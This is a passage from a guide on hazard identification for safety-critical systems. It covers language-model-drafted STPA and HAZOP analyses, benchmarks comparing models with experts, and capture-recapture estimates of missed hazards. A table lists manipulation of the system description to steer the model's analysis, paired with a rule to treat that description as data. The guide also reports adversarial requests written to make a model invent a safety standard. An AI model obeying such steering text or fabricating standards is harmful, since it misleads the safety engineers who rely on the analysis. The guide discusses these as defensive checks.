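Having a language model write the first draft saves the most time, but people then see a list before they have thought for themselves. The fault tree experiments suggest that they will be poor at noticing what is missing from it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which used a model to draft STPA scenarios for frontier AI, warns that such help can skew which scenarios people consider, and treats its results as candidates rather than a complete list.

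A team that writes its own list before asking a model for additions keeps its independence but saves less time. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), medical physicists, engineers and developers used four models to search a radiotherapy planning system for failures that an expert analysis might miss. The analyst should probably withhold the team's list from the model at first, as with human experts.

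A team can also run several models separately and compare their lists, but the result depends heavily on how the team matches entries. Tetteh and colleagues first matched entries by identifier, and the tool reported complete disagreement between models that had merely named the same controllers differently. When they matched by shared words, two models from one company agreed on 22% of unsafe control actions. When another program compared meanings, agreement rose to 75%. The team should therefore match at least a sample by hand before drawing conclusions from the overlap.

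### What changed after the first ChatGPT trials

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial of ChatGPT for STPA on automatic emergency braking and on a system that manages electricity demand. It concludes that ChatGPT might be too unreliable to use without human intervention. *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) describes automating as much as possible of the hazard analysis and risk assessment that ISO 26262 requires, but still considers expert review crucial. *Accelerating the Design Phase* (Nouri, 2024) explains that carmakers want this automation because every update to self-driving software has to go through rigorous safety processes, which slows the release of improvements.

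Coherence was another early problem. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM on their own. Neither model followed up on its answers to earlier prompts, which is a serious fault in STPA because each step builds on the last.

Later tools deal with this partly through the software around the model. When Tetteh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 analyse their own tool, it produced 156 unsafe control actions. Each was linked to a hazard and a safety constraint, but the software was designed to enforce those links. The choice of model also matters. On the same task, a pair of stronger models covered 18 of 21 expected topics, while GPT-4o and its smaller version covered 12. Newer models can therefore produce fuller and more orderly analyses, but these results don't show whether the entries are correct.

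### Comparing models with experts

To judge a model's list, a team needs to know how many entries are valid, how many of the valid ones are new, and how many known hazards are missing. Suppose experts have a reference list of 40 hazards and a model proposes 120, all different. The experts judge 45 of these valid, of which 30 are on their list and 15 are new. Then 37.5% of the model's entries are valid, a third of the valid ones are new, and 25% of the known hazards are missing. Reporting only the 15 new hazards would make the model look much better than reporting only the 75 invalid entries.

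In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Similar wording can describe different dangers, as with a valve that sticks open and one that sticks shut. Gemini produced the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. If 19% to 37% of those were valid, reviewers would have had about 7 to 13 useful scenarios per worksheet and 22 to 28 to reject. The models included GPT-4o, from 2024, so newer ones may score higher.

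Other comparisons are more favourable but harder to generalise. Fraunhofer IKS tried its workflow on a limited case of people and robots working together in manufacturing. The hazards were better than those from an off-the-shelf model, and the experts spent less effort than in traditional workshops, but the list was less complete than one made by experts alone. *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* reports a hazard recall of 92 for a system that helps people and robots take apart car batteries. This high score may not mean that the system finds nearly all hazards, because its developers introduced the metrics and recall depends on what the reference list includes.

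User satisfaction is weaker evidence, because an engineer could feel more confident after reading a long, well-written list even if it had a serious omission. In BAuA's *Potential Benefits of Artificial Intelligence for the Analysis of Occupational Safety Risks*, a German study of workplace safety, 28 experts accepted an assistant as a competent "sparring partner". Fraunhofer IESE says that engineers who used its tool felt more confident in their analysis.

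### A test on 3,000 automotive cases

The largest comparison, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 3,000 cases from industrial workshops and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. Every case concerned the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it should not. Given the malfunction, the resulting hazard and details of the traffic situation, the models had to describe the hazardous event, name the people at risk and rate the risk.

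With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. This was probably easy, because the input already listed the other road users. None scored above 0.2 for matching the expert's description of the event's causes and circumstances. Wu and colleagues found that the models often left out curves, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic, all of which affect whether a driver can avoid a crash.

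The models also did badly on the risk ratings. The table shows macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses for each rating level, then averages the levels so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows the score of a few simple rules, such as assigning the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

| Rating | Best result from any model | Simple rules |
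|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 |
| Resulting safety level | 0.261 | 0.171 |

Wu and colleagues ran each of the nine models with two kinds of prompt. The best model beat the rules on every rating, but the rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability. Asking the models to write out their reasoning also made them more likely to make a dangerous error, which was to rate a case QM, the lowest level, when experts had rated it ASIL A, B or C. The share of such cases rose from 14.9% to 41.0%.

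The correct answers in this test were expert judgements, and such ratings varied widely in Khastgir and colleagues' study. In this test, two engineers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, but they were reviewing existing answers, which probably makes agreement easier. The test also provides little evidence about how well models find hazards, since every model was given the hazard at the start.

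### Hazards of the analysis tool

A tool that helps find hazards can cause harm by hiding one. Tetteh and colleagues therefore applied STPA to tools like their own, treating the model, the automatic checks and the engineer as controllers. This table gives some of the hazards they found, with invented consequences for the hospital.

| Hazard of the tool | Possible consequence for the hospital | Protection |
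|---|---|---|
| The tool does not log a call to the model | Nobody can establish why a hazard is missing | A record of every call |
| The model's instructions change between runs | The list gets shorter and the team credits a safer design | A digital fingerprint of the instructions, stored with each run |
| Someone alters the system description to steer the result | The analysis no longer covers mix-ups of patients' images | Instructions to treat the description as data and report any commands in it |
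| The tool sends out a report with unresolved errors | Managers approve the system on the basis of a faulty draft | No email until the checks pass or an engineer gives a written reason |

These protections have limits. A fingerprint shows that a file has changed between runs, but not that it was wrong from the start. In one set of runs, the software also recorded eight cut-off answers from DeepSeek's model as "not applicable". The log shows that they were cut off, but a reviewer who reads only the table could mistake them for considered judgements.

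Tetteh and colleagues turned the hazards into eight rules for running such a tool and wrote 21 more about the analysis itself. They had models analyse the tool and searched the output for keywords linked to each rule. The stronger pair of models covered all eight rules for running the tool, but the models' instructions already contained those rules, seven of which were directions to raise the corresponding hazard. The runs without any rules are better evidence. In those runs, the weaker pair covered an average of 4.7 of the eight over three runs, compared with 3.0 when it had all the rules. This suggests that models can find many of these hazards from the tool's description alone, although a keyword match does not show that the entry makes sense.

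In a separate experiment, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests meant to make the model misbehave, such as by inventing a safety standard or skipping a type of unsafe control action. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score rose from 1.03 without rules to 1.85 with the 21 rules about analysis. Adding the eight rules for running the tool made no significant difference, as the team had expected, because those rules mostly govern logging and exports. No independent safety engineers scored the answers or the analyses. The experiment supports giving a model specific rules about how to write an analysis, but it does not show that the tool finds more real hazards.

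### Familiar hazards, filled gaps and long lists

Language models tend to repeat hazards that are common in published text. Tetteh and colleagues had models from four companies list possible losses for emergency braking. The lists had 7 to 13 entries, and all four included deaths in collisions, damaged property, trouble with regulators and spilled fluids. Most car safety engineers could name these losses without help. Only one of the four models mentioned a cyberattack, which is a reason to run more than one. However, models trained on much of the same text may miss the same hazards, as similar teams can.

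Feeding a model real reports doesn't remove this bias. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) generated scenarios from voluntary reports by people in aviation, and acknowledges that such reports favour hazards that somebody noticed and survived. *ARGOS* (2026) objects that existing tools typically start from a fixed list of a robot's functions, such as "lift", and retrieve known risks for each. A household robot that accepts any spoken request has no such list. *ARGOS* is promoting its own alternative, but the objection is sound for any system whose tasks the designers can't list in advance.

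Models also fill gaps in a description with plausible assumptions. In one of the automotive cases, the scenario printed by Wu and colleagues does not specify the shape of the road, but the model wrote that the road was straight. The expert's version had the car going downhill. The Chemical Engineer's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes a similar problem with a HAZOP tool, which sometimes reached conclusions that the information provided could not support. Better prompts improved the results over a week but never eliminated these errors. The analyst can ask the model to list its assumptions separately, but it may leave out important ones.

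Finally, reviewers get tired when they have many entries to check. On three conventional systems, the least thorough model that Tetteh and colleagues tried produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and the most thorough produced 183. At three minutes each, 183 entries take about nine hours to review. The entries also tend to have the same format and confident tone, whether the danger is serious or trivial. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool, it marked none of the 156 possible entries as not applicable, so it left all the sorting to the reviewers. A team can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting a few false entries and counting how many they accept.

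### When a model is worth using

Using models is still worthwhile, because wrong suggestions do little harm if people reject them and one right suggestion could prevent an accident. In the HAZOP comparison by Lee and colleagues, the cheapest model cost $0.011 per worksheet, so a team can afford to repeat the analysis after every design change and to investigate any hazard that appears only once. The team can also ask the model about subjects that none of its members know well, such as security.

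This argument assumes that the model adds to the team's own search. A company that replaces its workshop with a model loses whatever the radiographer or the maintenance engineer would have said, and saves money partly by searching less. Reviewing entries also takes far longer than generating them, so a team should request only as many as it has time to check properly. On present evidence, the team should not let a model set the risk ratings.

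### The imaging example

In this invented example, the hospital has the 23 hazards from its workshop and wants to know whether a model can add any. An analyst describes the system on two pages, leaving out patient data. She states that nobody has decided whether a radiologist will also look at the scans, because a model might otherwise assume that one will.

She then asks about one action at a time, starting with "issue All-Clear". For each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, she asks for at most three entries, each with the patient who could be hurt, the circumstances, the supporting sentence from the description and any assumptions. She runs the prompt three times with each of two models. She leaves the workshop's list out of the prompt so that she can use it to measure what the models miss.

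The radiologist checks the entries about diagnosis, and the maintenance engineer checks those about the scanner. If an entry depends on something that neither can confirm, the analyst asks the hospital's managers about it instead of adding it to the hazard list.

She also has to be careful about giving the models credit, because the imaging example has been public since 2018 and the paper that introduced it mentions an attacker who subverts the software that prepares the images. A model that proposes this attack may be repeating the paper. The metal implants and the scanner that reset to its factory settings are a fairer test, because she left them out of the description and the hospital never published its list.

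## Combining methods and estimating what was missed

The hospital in the imaging example could by now have a workshop list, a HAZOP worksheet, an STPA table and several pages of suggestions from a language model. It will get more from these methods if it uses them in an order that lets each one add something, and keeps some of the lists separate long enough to compare them. Merging everything at once would produce a long list full of duplicates without showing what was missing.

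### An order of work

Expert interviews should come first, with each expert answering alone, because experts who have read a HAZOP worksheet can no longer give unprompted answers, while the worksheet is no worse for being done later. The interviews also show which people, machines and workarounds belong in the system description, which every later step depends on. While the design is still easy to change, the analyst can vary its assumptions one at a time, as with an invented system.

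The next step is a systematic search using HAZOP, STPA or both. The people doing it should receive the facts from the interviews but not the hazards the experts named. For example, they would learn that the hospital borrows a scanner every summer, but not that the radiographer worries about it. This separation is a little artificial, and some hints will get through, but without it the overlap between the two lists is little use for estimating what both missed.

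The team then merges the lists, which is easier if everyone writes hazards in the same form. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe a hazardous scenario in three parts: what the system is doing, the state of its environment, and the decision it makes. In one example, an insulin pump is monitoring a patient, her blood sugar rises, and the pump keeps the infusion rate the same. They leave out the pump's estimate of her blood sugar, because a wrong estimate is only one possible cause. The team can therefore record a misread level and a bad response to a correct reading as two causes under one entry. The form doesn't suit every hazard. For example, a recall letter that goes to an old address involves no decision by the network, so it needs an ordinary description.

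Software principles and accident records work best after this, as cross-checks on the merged list. For each hazard, the team asks which requirement covers it. For each relevant accident, it asks whether the list includes the hazard behind it. If the hazard is missing, the team adds it and works out why the earlier steps missed it, because they may have missed others for the same reason. Starting with accidents would be quicker, but one vivid case could then dominate every interview. If the organisation has just had an accident, though, everyone is already thinking about it, so the interviewer may as well discuss it first and then move on. A language model is also best used at this stage, after people have written their own lists.

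Field events come last because there are none until the system is in use, but the team should decide before then who will receive reports and what will make it reopen the list. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking developers' scenarios against data from systems in operation, to see whether any real situation is missing. The team will also sometimes have to return to an earlier method. For example, if a HAZOP reveals that night porters move the scans, someone should interview a night porter. In the process McDermid and colleagues describe, most phases work from the whole system down to its parts, but a later one starts from individual failures and can change the earlier definition of safe operation.

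This order rests on separate findings about each method, not on a trial of the whole sequence. A team with limited time should probably shorten every step before dropping any, because a second hour with the same experts is likely to reveal fewer unexpected hazards than a first hour examining the data flows.

### What each method adds to the imaging example

| Method | A hazard it found | A hazard it could not have found | What supplies the missing hazard |
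|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | A suspicious mass that none of the three outputs covers | A network that detects a scanner's corner mark instead of the disease, which none of them had seen happen | Software principles |
| Changed assumptions | A booking system that cancels follow-up visits after an All-Clear | A scanner that returns to its factory settings, because the description never mentions settings | The maintenance engineer |
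| HAZOP | Images swapped between two patients | The suspicious mass, because nothing departs from the design intent | The radiologist |
| STPA | No feedback from patients who fall ill after an All-Clear | An attacker, who has no place in the control structure | Software principles or a security specialist |
| Software principles | Training that counts a missed disease and a needless treatment equally | A recall letter sent to an old address, because the software works as intended | Former patients |
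| Accident records | Labels that make a dangerous sign look harmless because doctors always treated it | Most needless treatments, because a patient who stays well raises no alarm | A table of every wrong output |
| Language model | A result that arrives after the patient has moved to another hospital | The scanner borrowed every summer, if the description omits it | A walk through the hospital |

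The hospital's details are invented, so the table shows how the methods can complement each other but not how often they do. In several rows, a person identifies the missed hazard, so inviting a security specialist and a former patient to the first round of interviews may take less work than adding another method. None of the methods can find a fault that doesn't exist yet, such as one in next year's version of the network.

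### Evidence that combining methods helps

Adding a second method's list can only increase the number of hazards found, so a team needs to know whether the second method adds more hazards than the first would have added with the same extra time or with new analysts.

In a benchmark exercise, several teams analyse the same plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes one in which seven teams studied a store of ammonia, a toxic gas. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, could visit the site once, and shared the answers to their questions. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) lists the teams' techniques, which included HAZOP, structured "what if" questions, checklists based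 on past accidents, and diagrams that work backwards from an accident to its causes.

The teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events. Lauridsen and colleagues warn in a footnote that this agreement concerns the scenarios that matter most for calculating risk. They say it would be misleading to extend it to accident prevention, where the techniques differ greatly in their ability to find hazards. The distinction makes sense. If any of five faults can burst a tank, an engineer has to know about all five to prevent the burst, but the tank threatens the same neighbours whichever fault causes it.

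The exercise can't show how much combining methods adds, because the teams generally combined several approaches and there was no clear comparison with teams that used only one. The detailed comparison of their hazard lists was also not published, partly for confidentiality, so outsiders can't calculate any team's coverage.

The teams agreed on the main events, but they also disagreed about how likely those events were. Their estimates of how often the connection between a truck and its unloading arm would fail differed by a factor of more than 10,000. Some differences came from unstated decisions about scope. For the same feed pipe, one team counted 10 metres and another counted 1,000.

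Other exercises add little. In an earlier one, from 1988 to 1990, the final results of 11 teams differed very widely, but according to Markert and colleagues the exercise did not allow a detailed enough examination of the causes. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, nine partners analysed a virtual hydrogen refuelling station to compare ways of calculating risk, and did not try to list every scenario. Such exercises are also hard to finish. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2018) reported that six of 11 volunteer teams completed a comparison of methods for analysing past accidents.

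*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarises older studies by Suokas that give the most direct support for combining methods. HAZOP found 89% of the known hazards of the kinds it looks for, but only 71% of those that appeared in accident reports, so accident records could have supplied hazards that HAZOP missed. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, which is a reason to use more than one analyst as well as more than one method. The studies covered conventional industry and don't show whether the same percentages apply to a system that learns.

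A better experiment would separate the effect of the method from that of the team. A plan on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes such an experiment for risk calculations. Two organisations would run the same software in the same quick way, and one of them would also run it in more detail. Comparing the two quick runs would show how much teams differ, and comparing one organisation's quick and detailed runs would show how much the method matters. Hazard researchers could do the same with two teams and two methods, provided that each team used its second method on a different but similar system, so that it couldn't rely on remembering its first list.

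### Estimating from the overlap between two lists

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not caught. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, they infer that they marked about half of the population. The Danish biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen used this method to estimate a population of plaice.

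For hazards, team A's list serves as the marked fish and team B's as the second catch. The estimated total is

N = a × b ÷ m

where a and b are the numbers of hazards on the two lists, and m is the number that appear on both. Suppose team A finds 30 hazards in the imaging system and team B finds 24, with 18 in common. Team A found 18 of team B's 24, or 75%. If team B's hazards are a fair sample of all the hazards, team A found about 75% of the total, which makes the total 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. The two lists together contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different hazards, so about four are missing.

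Software engineers used capture-recapture long before safety engineers tried it on hazards. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to Mills, who in 1972 planted errors in software and counted how many of them testers found. A year later, Basin proposed comparing the errors that two testers found, which avoided the need to plant any. In the early 1990s, Eick and colleagues applied the method to design inspections, where inspectors read a document separately before they met. The estimate helped to decide whether the document needed another inspection.

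Software researchers can check the estimate by giving inspectors documents with known errors. Briand and colleagues tested it on NASA professionals' inspections of requirements documents that contained between 15 and 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors they were rather inaccurate. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found the same tendency to underestimate in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and proposed a correction based on experience. Two teams doing a hazard analysis count as only two inspectors in the estimate, although each team may find more than one person would.

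### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose the imaging system has ten more hazards that neither team could see, perhaps because neither had a security specialist and both worked from a description that left out the patients' letters. These hazards don't change the lists or the overlap between them, so the estimate is still 40, but the true total is 50. The teams would think they had missed four hazards when they had missed 14, and they couldn't detect the error from the overlap.

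The estimate is also too low if some hazards are harder for both teams to find than others. Suppose there are 20 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any given easy hazard and a 30% chance of finding any given hard one. Each team will find about 18 easy hazards and six hard ones, or 24 in all. About 18 hazards will appear on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives an estimate of 24 × 24 ÷ 18 = 32 hazards, although there are 40. Since the teams have found about 30 between them, the estimate implies that two are missing when the real number is ten.

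The opposite error happens when teams specialise. If team A looks only for security problems and team B only for medical ones, their lists may barely overlap, and the formula will give a total that is far too high. The estimate therefore suits two teams with the same task better than, for example, an expert workshop and a set of accident reports.

Two contractors competing to supply equipment for a British military vehicle each kept a hazard log. Caseley and colleagues had one auditor compare the logs halfway through, and a second auditor, who had not seen the first one's result, compare them at the end.

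| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | In common | Both logs together | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, the formula implied that only about one hazard was missing and that each contractor had found over 85% of the total. But both contractors had worked from the same requirements and safety standard, using HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects. Caseley and colleagues regard the shared requirements and standard as reasons for confidence in the comparison. Sharing them does make the comparison fairer, but it also makes it more likely that both firms missed the same hazards. On the other hand, some unmatched hazards may have come from differences between the two designs, which would raise the estimate of missing hazards.

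Matching was another difficulty. One contractor listed stress, poor training and poor technical publications as separate hazards, while the other wrote only "human error". How analysts match such entries matters when the numbers are small. In the imaging example, a stricter analyst who accepted 15 matches instead of 18 would estimate a total of 48, with nine missing instead of four. The analyst should write down the matching rules first and report how the estimate changes under stricter and looser rules. Reviewers also need to remove false entries, because a false hazard that only one team listed raises the estimated total.

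With several teams, an estimate can allow for hazards that differ in difficulty. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which in its simplest version is

N = D + f × (k − 1) ÷ k

where k is the number of teams, D is the number of different hazards they found, and f is the number that only one team found. If four teams find 50 hazards, 16 of which appear on only one list, the estimate is 50 + 16 × 3 ÷ 4 = 62. Many hazards found only once suggest that others have escaped everyone. After ten years of research on software inspections, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations favoured this estimator, but that there was still a need for experience of using it in practice. It can't allow for ten hazards that no team could see, either.

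A team can still use the result to decide whether to keep looking. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) used simulation to test how far the estimates were from the truth and whether they led to the right decision about inspecting again. The second test is closer to what a hazard team needs. If the estimate is that 15 hazards are missing, the team should search again. If the estimate is one, the team has learned that its members found mostly the same hazards, and it should ask someone with a different background before it stops.

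The comparison is useful even if nobody trusts the estimate. The military contractors' unmatched hazards included ordinary ones such as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation, and the Ministry of Defence told the winning contractor about some it might have overlooked.

### Estimating new kinds of event in the field

Once the imaging system is in service, the hospital can learn from events. Suppose staff have recorded 200 wrong results, near misses and complaints, and have sorted them by type. Most types have occurred several times, but 12 of the events are the only ones of their type. The Good-Turing estimate, which takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a type not yet on record:

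12 ÷ 200 = 6%

This is because 12 of the 200 recorded events are the only ones of their type. Each of them would have been new if the other 199 had been recorded first. The next event should behave much like one picked at random from the record, so it has about a 6% chance of being a new type. If the hospital records 200 events a year, it can expect roughly one new type a month at first.

Twelve is a small number, so the true chance could easily be 3% or 9%. The estimate also depends on how staff sort the events. Separating "wrong patient, night shift" from "wrong patient, day shift" will produce more types that occur once, while using only "software problem" and "human error" may produce none. The hospital should choose the categories before counting, preferably one for each hazard. Even then, the estimate covers only events that people notice and report, and it doesn't predict how serious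 a new type will be. The 6% could be one fairly common nuisance or a hundred rare events, including a fatal one.

The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. A software update violates this assumption, because the new version may misread scans that the old one read correctly and may stop making some familiar mistakes. The 200 events then describe a system that the hospital no longer uses. A new scanner or a different group of patients has a similar effect, as does a campaign to encourage reporting, which changes what staff record even if the system behaves as before.

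After an update, the hospital should start a new count for events that depend on the network. Letters sent to old addresses don't depend on it, so the hospital can keep their history if someone has checked that the update did not change the address software. If five of the first 20 events after the update are the only ones of their type, the estimate jumps to 25%, which fairly reflects how little the hospital knows about the new version. If the supplier updates the network every month, the hospital will have only about 17 events per version, too few for a useful estimate. The supplier could combine reports from many hospitals, but only those that run the same version under similar conditions.

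### Testing whether a finding applies elsewhere

A merged list contains findings from other industries, accidents and hypothetical systems, and some of these findings will be too broad. For each borrowed finding, the team should note the assumption behind it, state which systems it applies to, and look for a counterexample in another domain.

An analyst of delivery robots might find that keeping the same speed and direction is the safest response to a doubtful sensor reading, because swerving startles pedestrians. This finding applies to slow robots on pavements and depends on nothing important changing while the robot carries on. An insulin pump, by contrast, can harm a patient by keeping the same rate while her blood sugar rises. For other systems, the team should therefore ask whether carrying on would do more harm than changing the system's behaviour, rather than assume that the finding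 holds.

The description of where a finding applies usually needs more detail than people first give it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that some sensors cannot detect translucent walls or doors, so a finding that a robot reliably avoids walls in offices might hold only in offices without glass partitions. They also advise developers of a shuttle for pedestrian areas to treat children and adults as separate elements of the environment, because a finding about "people" may be based entirely on adults.

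Searching for a counterexample works best on a system that differs in one important way, such as having no person nearby or changing while in service. One can also keep the machine and change only its surroundings, as McDermid and colleagues do when they imagine the same robot in a factory and in a retirement home.

Failing to find a counterexample in half an hour is weak evidence that a finding is general. Sometimes the search shows that the finding is too narrow, as with the updates that SASWG's experts listed only for cars.

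### What an assessor should ask to see

An independent assessor often receives only the final list of hazards, but also needs the working papers, because the list shows little about how the team produced it. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, says that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. The assessor should therefore begin by asking what the team did not investigate, because a team that answers "nothing" has probably not thought about it.

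Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, argues that any decent method comes with a test of relative completeness, usually an informal one, which the team can use to check that it has finished. For HAZOP, the team could show that it had applied every guide word to every flow. This completeness is relative to the description of the system, so the test doesn't detect flows missing from that description.

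| What to ask for | Sign of a weak analysis |
|---|---|
| Each expert's answers before anyone merged them | The team kept only the merged list |
| The system description, and the date when someone last compared it with the real site | Nobody on the team has visited the site |
| Rejected entries, with reasons | There are none, or they all have the same reason |
| The overlap between separate lists, with the matching rules | The team quotes a coverage figure but never mentions independence |
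| The assumption behind each borrowed finding | The finding would fit any system |
| Changes to the design or procedures that followed from the analysis | Every hazard already had a protection before the analysis began |
| The procedure for reopening the list | The last revision is older than the current software |

One weak sign doesn't prove that the list is bad. For example, a mature product may already have protection against most of its hazards. Several weak signs would justify a closer look.

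The assessor should also ask who led the work and how accurate the team's documents were. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies*, a study of oil and gas facilities in Indonesia, focuses on the accuracy of process information and the facilitators' operational experience as possible influences on how completely teams identify safeguards. McDermid and colleagues separate errors in an autonomous system's picture of the world from decisions that would be undesirable even if that picture were perfect. The assessor can also ask for an example of each. If the team's list contains only the first kind, the team may never have questioned the system's decisions.

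The number of hazards on a list is a poor measure of its quality. Briand and colleagues describe a similar problem in software inspection, where a required number of defects may tempt inspectors to find just enough to pass. A company that requires at least 50 hazards will probably get 50, including some that repeat the same hazard in different words.

Finally, the assessor should test the list against something the team did not choose. Hawkins and colleagues suggest an independent review by a qualified person, or further analysis such as simulation. A quicker test is to spend an hour with a night-shift radiographer who took no part in the work. If in the first ten minutes she names two real hazards that are missing from the list, the team should resume interviews, even if it has estimated that few hazards remain.
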